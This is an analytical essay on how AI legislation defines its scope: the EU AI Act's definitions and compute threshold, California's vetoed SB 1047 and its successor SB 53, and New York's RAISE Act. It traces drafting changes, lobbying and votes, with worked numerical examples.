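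Parliament's recitals also supported both narrow and broad definitions of AI. One distinguished AI from "simpler software systems", while the next warned that comparatively simple techniques, such as decision trees, could create legal gaps that needed to be addressed. This resembles the deliberate ambiguity that Grundfest and Pritchard described, in which each side can find a sentence to quote. It could equally have arisen because many people worked on a long text.

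If the owner had typed in "4 cones per degree" from experience, the forecast would still have been 112 cones, but the system would not have counted as AI. Both the Council's 2022 text and the recitals of the final law exclude systems that only follow rules written by people. The definition therefore depends on where the 4 came from, not on how the forecast might affect people.

### What the Commission's guidelines exclude

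The act requires the European Commission to explain its definition of an AI system. The Commission released a first version on February 6, 2025, four days after the definition began to apply, and adopted the final version in July as *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025).

The guidelines split Article 3(1) into seven elements, most of which exclude very little. A system has enough autonomy if a person supplies the input and the system produces an output that nobody specified exactly. Adaptiveness is optional, because the article provides only that a system "may" have it. Almost all the work of separating AI from other software therefore falls to the word "infers", and the Commission lists four kinds of system that do not infer enough:

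- systems that speed up or approximate established mathematical methods, such as machine-learning shortcuts inside a physics-based weather simulation
- basic data processing, such as sorting a customer database, using a standard spreadsheet or displaying average sales on a dashboard
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions by fixed rules
- simple predictions that a basic statistical rule could match, such as using last week's average temperature to forecast tomorrow's

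The ice cream forecast probably falls into the last group. Regression in general is harder to classify. The guidelines exclude systems that "accelerate and approximate" well-established optimization methods "such as linear or logistic regression". Read strictly, this excludes software that speeds up regression, but not regression itself. Many readers interpreted it more broadly. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, reported that the Commission had excluded systems based on logistic regression in response to a request. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), on the law-firm blog Data Protection Report, said regression "could" fall outside the law.

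The act treats scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, but only if an AI system does the scoring. A bank can use logistic regression to estimate whether a borrower will repay. If regression is outside the definition of an AI system, a bank could avoid the act's high-risk duties by keeping this older method, even though a rejected applicant is no better off. Under the guidelines, one sign that a system is excluded is that people have used it for many years, a criterion that helps to identify familiar software but is a poor guide to harm.

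Data Protection Report found no obvious logic behind the examples in the Commission's guidelines and thought they had worsened a contradiction in the law's recitals over rules written by people. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, also criticized the guidelines. The Commission rules out any exhaustive list or automatic test. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

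So the negotiators passed a broad definition and left the argument over regression to the Commission, as the theory that vagueness wins votes predicts. They took little risk. As the Commission points out, the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the act, because its duties mostly depend on narrower lists of prohibited and high-risk uses. A vague definition is much easier to agree on when meeting it usually creates no duties.

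### How general-purpose models entered the law

The 2021 draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models. It regulated systems by their intended purpose, which general-purpose models lack. The Council's 2021 compromise turned this gap into an exemption, so releasing a general-purpose system would not trigger any requirements.

By December 2022 the Council had reversed course. Its new text covered systems that perform "generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition and translation. Some of the high-risk rules would apply to them, but the Commission would decide how in a later measure, and member governments would "keep the final say". Developers were exempt if their instructions excluded all high-risk uses in good faith. The employers' federation BusinessEurope objected that broad regulation of general-purpose systems conflicted with the act's risk-based approach. OpenAI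 had released ChatGPT six days before ministers adopted the text, and general-purpose AI soon drew far more attention.

Parliament responded by defining a "foundation model" as an AI model trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. It also defined "large training runs" as those that need computing resources "above a very high threshold", but did not give a number. Members still adopted the whole package by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's online file, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

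### A capability test with a number attached

The final act uses a capability test for its top tier. Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities shown by "the most advanced" general-purpose models. The recitals repeat this test in *Chapter V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's online copy of the act.

The bar set by this test rises as the technology improves, so the test should never need an amendment. But it is unclear how it applies to a model that matches the leaders at mathematics and lags far behind them at biology. It is also unclear how many models count as "the most advanced". If only the best one does, the category is nearly empty, while a top 20 would include models well behind the leader.

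To make the test easier to apply, Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, unless its developer can show why it should not be in the top tier. According to the European Commission, training such a model costs tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies develop models with systemic risk. The threshold is a tenth of the 10^26 in American state laws. It was low enough to include an existing model, OpenAI's GPT-4, whereas no existing model had reached 10^26 when that figure was new.

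Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^25, operations. The procedure in the European Commission's *Article 52* then works as follows:

1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will meet it, which may be before training ends.
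2. With the notification, the developer may argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the model stays in the top tier.
4. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk and keeps it up to date.

The burden of proof is therefore on the developer. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* describes the rebuttal as a showing that the model's capabilities are inferior to those of the most advanced models. Article 52 is worded a little differently. Under it, the developer has to show that the model doesn't present systemic risks even though it meets the condition. Weak capabilities would be good evidence of that, but a developer might also point to a narrow field of use.

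The Commission can also place models below the compute threshold in the top tier. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, so the presumption would not apply. The model might still be highly capable if its developer had distilled it from a much stronger one. The Commission could then designate it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, using criteria such as size, benchmark results and number of users. The developer could ask for reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists this power and the lower threshold among the reasons the EU regime covers more models than any American state law.

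Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, through a delegated act. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within a few months, but neither has to vote in favor. In California, the legislature must pass a new law to change the threshold. Maldonado prefers the European method and thinks Congress should go further by having a federal agency develop a definition based on capability.

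It is unclear whether the compute threshold should rise or fall. As developers learn to get more from the same amount of compute, a model trained with 10^25 operations becomes more capable, so a legislator worried about absolute danger might prefer to lower the threshold. But as the leading models use more compute, the same model falls further behind them. That is a reason to raise the threshold under Article 3(64), because its definition is relative to the leading models.

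### Later guidelines and the 2026 text

The act's definition of a general-purpose model is vague because it depends on whether a model shows "significant generality". The Commission added a numerical threshold only after the law had passed. According to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it adopted guidelines on July 18, 2025, about two weeks before the duties on developers of these models took effect. Their rough test is that a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible as a developer if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

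In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission had proposed the package because of practical delays, including late appointments of national authorities and missing technical standards. The amendments did not change the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the law as of July 27, 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations and marks no changes to the article.

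By then the largest models far exceeded the threshold. Maldonado notes that Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, was the first to pass 10^26 operations, in February 2025, and cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will be above that level, at least ten times the European threshold, by 2027. The power to update the threshold may go unused, though the developer of an outdated model can still try to rebut the presumption.

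### The resistance of France, Germany and Italy

In November 2023, near the end of negotiations, the EU's three largest countries, Germany, France and Italy, objected to binding rules for foundation models. Their joint paper, reported by Rinke in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*, called instead for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and opposed "un-tested norms". They argued that the risks lay in how people apply AI, and that the act was meant to regulate applications and "not the technology as such". Euractiv (2023) reported that the codes would have no sanctions at first.

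The threat was serious because the three governments needed only one ally to block the law. Most Council decisions need the support of 55 percent of member countries representing 65 percent of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have about 47 percent of the population, so the other countries could not reach 65 percent without them. EU rules also require at least four countries to block a law. If Germany had changed sides, France and Italy would have had only about 28 percent and needed allies with roughly another 7 percent.

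But Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, urged the three governments not to give in to the technology industry's claims that the act would curb innovation, as ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023) reported. Parliament, whose approval was necessary, also wanted binding rules.

Negotiators reached a deal on December 8, 2023. All developers of general-purpose models would mainly have to document their models and respect copyright. Developers of models with systemic risk would also have to evaluate them, reduce risks and report serious incidents. The ambassadors of all 27 countries approved the text on February 2, 2024. Parliament passed it on March 13 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council gave final approval on May 21.

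### Did the threshold ease agreement?

The compute threshold probably helped the Act pass, mainly because it was high. It limited the heaviest duties to a few companies, most of them American. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, the European developers with the most to lose, had not announced any model above 10^25 operations when negotiators made the deal. A reference to "the most advanced" models would probably have spared them too, but they would have had to rely on the Commission's interpretation. The threshold gave them more certainty, at least until they trained a model that exceeded it.

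But the three governments had objected to binding rules on the models themselves, not to a vague definition, so no definition could fully answer them. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, they wanted the same voluntary rules for large and small providers because they feared that if a code bound only the large, mostly American ones, customers would trust European companies less. A threshold that exempted Europe's start-ups from the strictest rules may have served the governments' interests, but it went against their stated argument.

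Other parts of the deal were closer to what they had asked for. The act kept codes of practice as a way for developers to show that they comply, though not as a replacement for the law. It postponed fines on developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, a year after their duties began, which partly met the request for no initial sanctions. It also exempted developers of open-source models, including Mistral, from some documentation duties unless their models had systemic risk.

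Parliament's votes do not suggest that precision won much support either. Excluding abstentions, 95 percent of members voted for the 2023 package, which had no compute threshold, and 92 percent voted for the final law, which had one. The two texts differed in hundreds of other ways, so the small decline is weak evidence of the threshold's effect. But the 2023 vote shows that a large majority was possible without a threshold.

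The best argument for the threshold is that it can be adjusted. In 2022 the member governments took away the Commission's power to amend the list of AI techniques, but in 2024 they let it change the compute threshold. Changing the list could have brought ordinary software companies across Europe under the law, while changing the threshold would affect only a few developers of very large models and looked more like technical maintenance. That made it easier to accept a number everyone expected to become outdated. Still, within days of the deal, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer invent.

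## California's SB 1047: a compute and cost threshold that passed and was vetoed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers and guard against any they found. It initially set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the 10^25 that European negotiators had agreed on two months earlier. Both chambers of the California legislature passed the bill by wide margins in August. By then, thresholds for compute and cost determined which new models it covered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, arguing mainly that compute and cost were the wrong things to measure.

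Wiener had chosen 10^26 partly because no model had reached it. In an explanation printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's (2024) analysis of the bill, he wrote that the largest models so far had used only about 10^25 operations, and that tests of them had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities. He added that nobody could rule out such capabilities in much larger models without testing them. Eric He (2024) suggested in *As Congress stalls on AI regulation, sweeping California proposal would set benchmark* that a bill about models that didn't exist yet might also provoke less opposition than one about current models.

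### From "similar performance" to $100 million

The first version of Wiener's bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", as well as any model likely to have "similar performance" on common benchmarks. It also covered models that fell short on a particular benchmark but were "of otherwise similar general capability". The aim was to keep covering powerful models as developers learned to build them with less compute.

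Even the numerical threshold was unclear, because "in 2024" could be read as limiting it to models trained that year. The Judiciary Committee explained in a footnote that the phrase was left over from earlier drafting, and Wiener agreed to delete it.

By the time the committee considered the bill on April 2, Wiener had dropped the "otherwise similar" clause and tied the performance test to a fixed year. The bill now covered any model trained with enough compute to match what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024, so the required level of ability would stay the same while the compute needed to reach it fell. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce still saw "little to no certainty" about what the test would mean in practice. The committee agreed that the definition lacked clarity and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. Wiener promised to work on it, but his April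 16 version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), kept the same test and named no benchmarks. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* lists vagueness among the complaints about the test.

The Senate passed the bill on May 21 with this clause still in it. By then, the bill faced a campaign against it by start-ups and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and modify. Wiener (2024) wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that he had met many of them, along with academics, and was considering changes to the definition. He then announced at a town hall that the bill would cover only models that also cost at least $100 million to train. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, according to the newsletter Transformer. The June 2024 amendments added the cost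 test and deleted the similar-performance clause.

An "or" had become an "and", and the bill's scope would now shrink as computing became cheaper. A model had to pass both tests, so the effective threshold was

the larger of 10^26 operations and the number of operations that $100 million buys.

*SB 1047 is weakened*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a supporter of the bill, cites a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100 chips. At the lower price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost test had arguably become stricter than the compute test before the bill reached the governor. The table shows three hypothetical models trained in 2026, assuming that 10^26 operations then cost $50 million.

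| Training compute | Cost | April 2024 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^25, but as capable as a 10^26 model of 2024 | $30 million | Covered | Not covered |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | $75 million | Covered | Not covered |
| 3 × 10^26 | $150 million | Covered | Covered |

The LessWrong post objected that the law would now become weaker over time instead of stricter. Some readers replied that the harm would be small because frontier companies would spend far more than $100 million anyway.

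The start-ups got most of what they had asked for on scope, but many still opposed the bill. The investor Y Combinator and more than 140 companies wrote to legislators that they appreciated the amendments so far but still objected to the bill, as ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported. The Chamber of Commerce also remained opposed after the benchmark clause was removed.

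The clearer definition drew new criticism in June 2024, when a coalition argued in the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) that the cost of a training run is hard to state and that regulators would have reason to search through companies' accounts. The bill avoided part of this problem by using average cloud prices instead of a company's actual spending. The coalition's other objection, that falling prices would lead the bill to treat identical models differently, was harder to answer. Suppose a company trains a model with 1.4 × 10^26 operations when 10^26 operations cost $75 million. The training costs $105 million, so the bill applies. If the price falls to $60 million six months later, a rival can train an identical model for $84 million and have no duties under the bill.

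Y Combinator also argued that courts could apply the bill to Google's search algorithm and "even pedestrian software". Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, answered that the two thresholds made such a reading impossible. He was right unless someone spent $100 million on computing to train a search algorithm. Y Combinator read the bill as broadly as possible even though its threshold was exact, so such readings are poor evidence that a definition is vague.

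### Who answers for a modified model

Open-source developers worried more about the bill's requirements for models after release. The bill's first version classed any modified copy of a covered model as a "derivative model" and required the original developer to take precautions against harm from it, however much other people had changed it. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that start-ups feared companies like Meta would stop publishing their models, leaving small firms with nothing to build on.

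Wiener responded with a rule for fine-tuning. Under the June amendments, anyone who fine-tuned a model with more than 25 percent of its original compute would be responsible for the result. Legislators soon replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which a company could check without knowing how much compute the original developer had used. In August Wiener added a cost floor of $10 million for fine-tuning. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the floor was meant to further protect open-source developers.

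The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) doubted that the fixed threshold was set at the right level. Leaked specifications suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI said a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens, or about 65 million times fewer than GPT-4's training data. Someone could therefore make a safe model dangerous with a tiny amount of fine-tuning, and the original developer would still be responsible for it.

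The August floor also seems to have created a gap. In the final text, a copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one, unless someone had also combined it with other software. The thresholds were exact, but Wiener probably did not intend this result.

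### A threshold that could mostly go up

The Assembly committee also wanted a way to update the compute figures. It thought better methods might make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous, or that models trained with 10^26 could prove harmless, in which case regulators would waste time on small models while others trained with 10^27 or 10^28 operations were in use. Its amendments let a new Frontier Model Division reset the figures every year from 2027. Wiener's August amendments dropped the division and gave the job to the existing Government Operations Agency, with a Board of Frontier Models required to approve the agency's regulations.

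SB 1047 exempted developers who spent less than its floors of $100 million and $10 million. Small companies were promised that only the legislature could change these amounts, apart from annual adjustments for inflation. The blogger Zvi (2024) put the exemption and the limit on changing it near the top of his summary in *Guide to SB 1047*.

The promise made the agency's power to lower the threshold nearly useless. If 10^26 operations cost $50 million, lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would cover no additional models, because the cost test would still exclude everything below 2 × 10^26. The agency could, however, exempt more models by raising the compute threshold above 2 × 10^26. Wiener told Y Combinator that a flexible threshold would let the law adapt as people learned more about AI safety. In practice, the agency could easily adapt it only if people learned that models were less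 dangerous than expected.

### The fight over duties

Most of the opponents' complaints were about the duties the bill placed on developers of covered models. These duties depended on judgment, even though the bill's scope was exact. Under the final text, developers had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm". They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The term covered mass casualties from chemical or biological weapons, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure, and "other grave harms" of comparable severity.

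The National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) called the standards for covered models "exceedingly ambiguous" and objected to criminal liability. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* said the new cost threshold was almost the only real change, and complained that developers would have to sign statements under an ambiguous definition of critical harm. In an August letter to Wiener, House Science Committee Democrats objected to the bill's focus on hypothetical risks and predicted that its liability rules would make developers stop releasing open models.

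Wiener changed many of these provisions too, as Calvin's overview and the final text show.

| Objection to the duties | Who raised it | What Wiener changed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers could go to prison | Y Combinator, NVCA | Removed the penalty for perjury |
| Developers would pay for other people's misuse | House Science Committee Democrats | Limited liability to harm that the developer's model caused or materially enabled |
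| Nobody can shut down a published model | Open-source developers | Limited the shutdown duty to models the developer controls |
| The standard of care is unclear | NVCA | Replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a familiar legal standard |
| The new regulator would be too powerful | Context Fund | Abolished the Frontier Model Division but kept the board |

The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, pushed for stricter audit rules, arguing that companies should not assess themselves. The Assembly committee added mandatory outside audits starting in 2028, and the final text moved the start date up to 2026.

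Zvi credits Anthropic with many of the last changes, and most of the August amendments concerned duties and enforcement. Anthropic then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. This was the clearest shift by a major developer, and it had little to do with the definition of a covered model. OpenAI came out against the bill in the same week. According to Fortune (2024), it argued that AI regulation belonged to the federal government and that companies would leave California. No change to the threshold could have resolved either objection. Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco in Congress, also announced her opposition the day after Wiener published the amendments.

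### The votes

The bill passed both houses of the legislature by wide margins. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* shows that the Senate Appropriations Committee voted 7 to 0 on May 6 to place it on the suspense file, where the committee holds expensive bills for a later decision. The full Senate passed it 32 to 1 on May 21. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

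Between the two Senate votes, amendments made the definition clearer and narrower and the duties lighter, yet the number of senators voting no rose from one to nine. The opposition campaign grew over the same months, so the clearer wording shouldn't be blamed for the increase, and the bill might have lost more votes without the amendments. But the Senate had already passed the vague version almost unanimously, so a more precise definition could gain very few votes there.

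Overriding a veto in California takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. In August, the bill had received enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly. The legislature did not override Newsom's veto.

### Newsom's objection and the filter reply

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) framed the debate as whether to base regulation on cost and computations or on a system's "actual risks". He warned that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, involved critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would hold a large model to strict standards even when the model performed "the most basic functions".

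The Chamber of Commerce coalition had made the same argument in April, accusing Wiener of "equating model size to risk". Newsom wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences. He did not object to liability, shutdown duties or audits.

Wiener had answered the argument about size in his July letter to Y Combinator, where he called the threshold "a clear way to exclude" models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm. On this view, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations isn't necessarily dangerous, but it is large enough to be worth testing.

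The reply is fairly convincing for harmless large models, whose developers would lose some time and money on tests. It was more convincing in the spring, when the bill still exempted models that were plainly no more capable than ones already known to be safe. The Assembly committee removed that exemption in June. Under the final text, a developer whose model passed every test would still have had to follow a safety protocol and pay for yearly audits.

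Small dangerous models are a bigger problem for the reply that the threshold is a filter, because the bill would not have covered models below it. Wiener's evidence came from tests of the general-purpose models of 2024, and a later model might do much more with the same compute. The similar-performance clause would have covered some of these later models, but Wiener had deleted it after critics called it unclear and start-ups asked for protection. The amendments thus made the definition precise but more vulnerable to Newsom's objection. Even the old clause would probably have missed a specialized biology model, since it measured general performance. SB 1047 also lacked the lower threshold that Biden's executive order set for such models.

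Newsom's alternative, regulating AI by its use, also had a gap. It works for a system that screens job applicants, because regulators can require the company using it to follow rules, but it works much less well against a terrorist group planning to build a weapon. Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, which backed the bill, had made this point at Wiener's town hall, saying that the attack is already illegal and that this will not stop the group. Safeguards have to come earlier, while only the developer has the model.

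Senator Wiener's office complained that Newsom, in his veto message, criticized the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Both criticisms can be true, because a size threshold can include a harmless large model and miss a dangerous small one. Newsom's call for a law that keeps pace with technology was less fair, since he did not mention that a state agency could update the compute threshold. He could have objected that the cost floor left the agency little room to do so.

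Newsom's veto message may not give all his reasons for rejecting SB 1047. If it does, the bill is a clear case of a precise definition failing because it measured the wrong thing. But the companies that lobbied against the bill cared at least as much about the duties it imposed, and Newsom opened the message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. In 2025, after receiving a report he had commissioned from experts, he signed SB 53, a narrower law that kept the 10^26 threshold. The California Legislature conceded in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies might someday pose "significant catastrophic risk". Newsom's objection to SB 1047 therefore also applied to SB 53, but he probably found a crude measure easier to accept once the law demanded less of the companies it covered.

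## SB 53 and the laws modelled on it in New York and Illinois

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three experts to advise California on governing frontier AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Wiener drew on their group's report for a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. New York then rewrote its frontier AI law to use California's definitions, and Illinois copied them in 2026. All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and put most of their duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

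### What the California Report advised

The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on June 17, 2025, after receiving more than 60 responses to a draft. The report took no position on any bill, but it included a chapter on how a law should decide whom it covers. It advised legislators to pick the measure that fits their aim. Company size suits a legislature that wants to protect start-ups, while a legislature that wants to prevent the misuse of dangerous abilities should look at models' test results.

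They also asked how early a developer can know that a law applies, how hard the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Developers can estimate compute early, but they can count users only after releasing a model, which is too late for a rule about choosing training data.

Two of their warnings applied directly to SB 53. One was that training compute "should not be used alone". If legislators used it at all, it would probably work best as an initial filter, an easy way to find developers who deserve a closer look. The other was that generic tests of a developer's size are "generally undesirable". A size test could miss small companies like China's DeepSeek, which can build influential and possibly dangerous models, and might cover a huge company that works in another industry and is only experimenting with AI.

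Bommasani and colleagues also wanted a way to update any threshold, including by replacing the measure itself. They cited the EU's AI Act, which has additional criteria and a scientific panel, as an example.

### How SB 53 became narrower

Wiener revised SB 53 in July 2025 to follow the report, after the California Senate had passed the bill by 37 votes to 0. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on July 16, the bill covered anyone who had trained at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Its definition of a foundation model closely resembled the European Parliament's 2023 definition. Once a developer had trained one model above the threshold, it had to publish a report on every new foundation model it released, however small.

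From 2027, the Attorney General would have updated the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Under the July text, the Attorney General had to consider how early a developer could know whether it was covered, how simple the test was, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. These are the three practical questions from the California Report. The Attorney General could not have added poorly funded developers, or those well behind the frontier, without a new law.

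Wiener had changed most of this by September 5. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes in a second analysis, for a September 11 hearing, and said they were meant to address opponents' concerns.

| Part of the bill | Early July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Anyone who had trained a model above 10^26 operations | The same, but only with annual revenue above $500 million |
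| Models covered | All of those developers' foundation models | Only models above 10^26 operations |
| Who updates the definition | The Attorney General, by regulation | The legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Dangerous abilities | A separate definition of "dangerous capability" | Part of the definition of "catastrophic risk" |
| Minimum size of a catastrophe | Over 100 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage | Over 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage |

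In July the committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, and the September amendments raised it to $500 million. Those amendments also created lighter duties for developers who meet the compute test but not the revenue test. These developers must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Only a "large frontier developer", which meets both tests, has to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

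Folding "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk" changed the meaning. The July list included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". Under the final definition, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If criminals used a model to help them shut down a power grid and directed each step themselves, the attack would fall outside that clause no matter how much damage it did. The lower casualty figure, however, broadened the definition.

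The final text of SB 53 departs from the California Report by relying on compute, adding the kind of size test the report had warned against, and letting only the legislature update either number. But combining the two tests avoids one of the problems with size tests, because a large retailer that merely buys AI services does not meet the compute test. SB 53 also uses compute roughly as the filter that Bommasani and colleagues had in mind. An exact number sets the law's scope, and the harder judgment about capability comes later, in a document where large frontier developers must set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and explain how they test for them.

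### Who changed position

Anthropic supported SB 53 outright, whereas it had said only that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In its letter to the committee, it welcomed disclosure rules instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts" and said that it and many other frontier developers already followed most of the practices in the bill. It also approved of the exemptions for smaller companies, but wrote much more about the bill's duties.

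The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association took a position of "oppose unless amended" on SB 53, which is softer than outright opposition. They told Wiener that the bill "should focus on model risk, not developer size", and quoted the California Report's passage about DeepSeek. A year earlier, start-ups had fought to keep small companies out of SB 1047, but these trade groups objected that SB 53 left small companies out. Their argument is reasonable, but it also suits large companies, which would otherwise have duties that their smaller rivals escape. The groups also asked for clearer wording, mainly in the whistleblower rules, where they called the phrase "specific and substantial danger" inherently subjective.

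Removing the Attorney General's power is the best test here of whether precision wins support, because it made the law's future scope more predictable without changing which developers it covered at first. The result is inconclusive, since the trade groups thanked Wiener for recent improvements but still opposed the bill, and the committee noted that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments.

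Wiener hardly needed the changes to win over legislators. The bill had already passed the Senate unanimously, the Assembly's judiciary committee 12 to 0 and its privacy committee 10 to 0. Newsom, who had vetoed the last bill, was less certain to support this one. The law he signed had a higher revenue threshold, no outside audits and a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft. Because so many things changed at once, we can't tell from his signature how much the definition mattered.

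### New York replaces its own definition

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on June 12, 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, borrowed SB 1047's approach, defining a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Developers would calculate that cost from published cloud prices, according to *RTFB the RAISE Act*, an online commentary on the bill.

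The act also counted some distilled models as frontier models. The version introduced in the legislature, published by the New York State Senate, covered any model made by distilling a frontier model, even one that a student distilled on a rented computer for $200. Legislators later limited the clause to distilled models whose computing cost more than $5 million. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that the act defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

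This clause mainly affected the smaller models of companies that the act already covered. Justine Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, points out that the duties applied only to "large developers", who had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling a rival's model would have built a frontier model, but it would have had no duties until it had built 17 such models.

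Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. In a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect in January 2027. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments removed the cost threshold and the distillation clause, leaving California's compute test. They also replaced the test of total spending with a $500 million revenue test.

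The act's scope already consisted mostly of exact numbers, although Hochul's memorandum reads like a complaint about vagueness. The exception was the distillation clause, which would have required someone to judge whether two models had similar capabilities. The duties were much less exact. The original act barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". New York's amendments removed this ban, which SB 53 did not contain. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes.

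The new definition was narrower than the old one in some ways and broader in others. The next table applies both definitions to five imaginary cases, assuming that 10^26 operations cost $50 million. The large company has $10 billion in revenue and has already spent well over $100 million training frontier models. The start-up has $50 million in revenue and has trained no other frontier model.

| Case | Duties under the original RAISE Act | Duties under California's wording |
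|---|---|---|
| Large company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations for $150 million | Full | Full |
| Large company trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations for $75 million | None for this model | Full |
| Large company distills a model with 2 × 10^25 operations for $10 million | Full | None for this model |
| Start-up trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations for $150 million | Full | Light |
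| Start-up distills a rival's model with 2 × 10^25 operations for $10 million | None | None |

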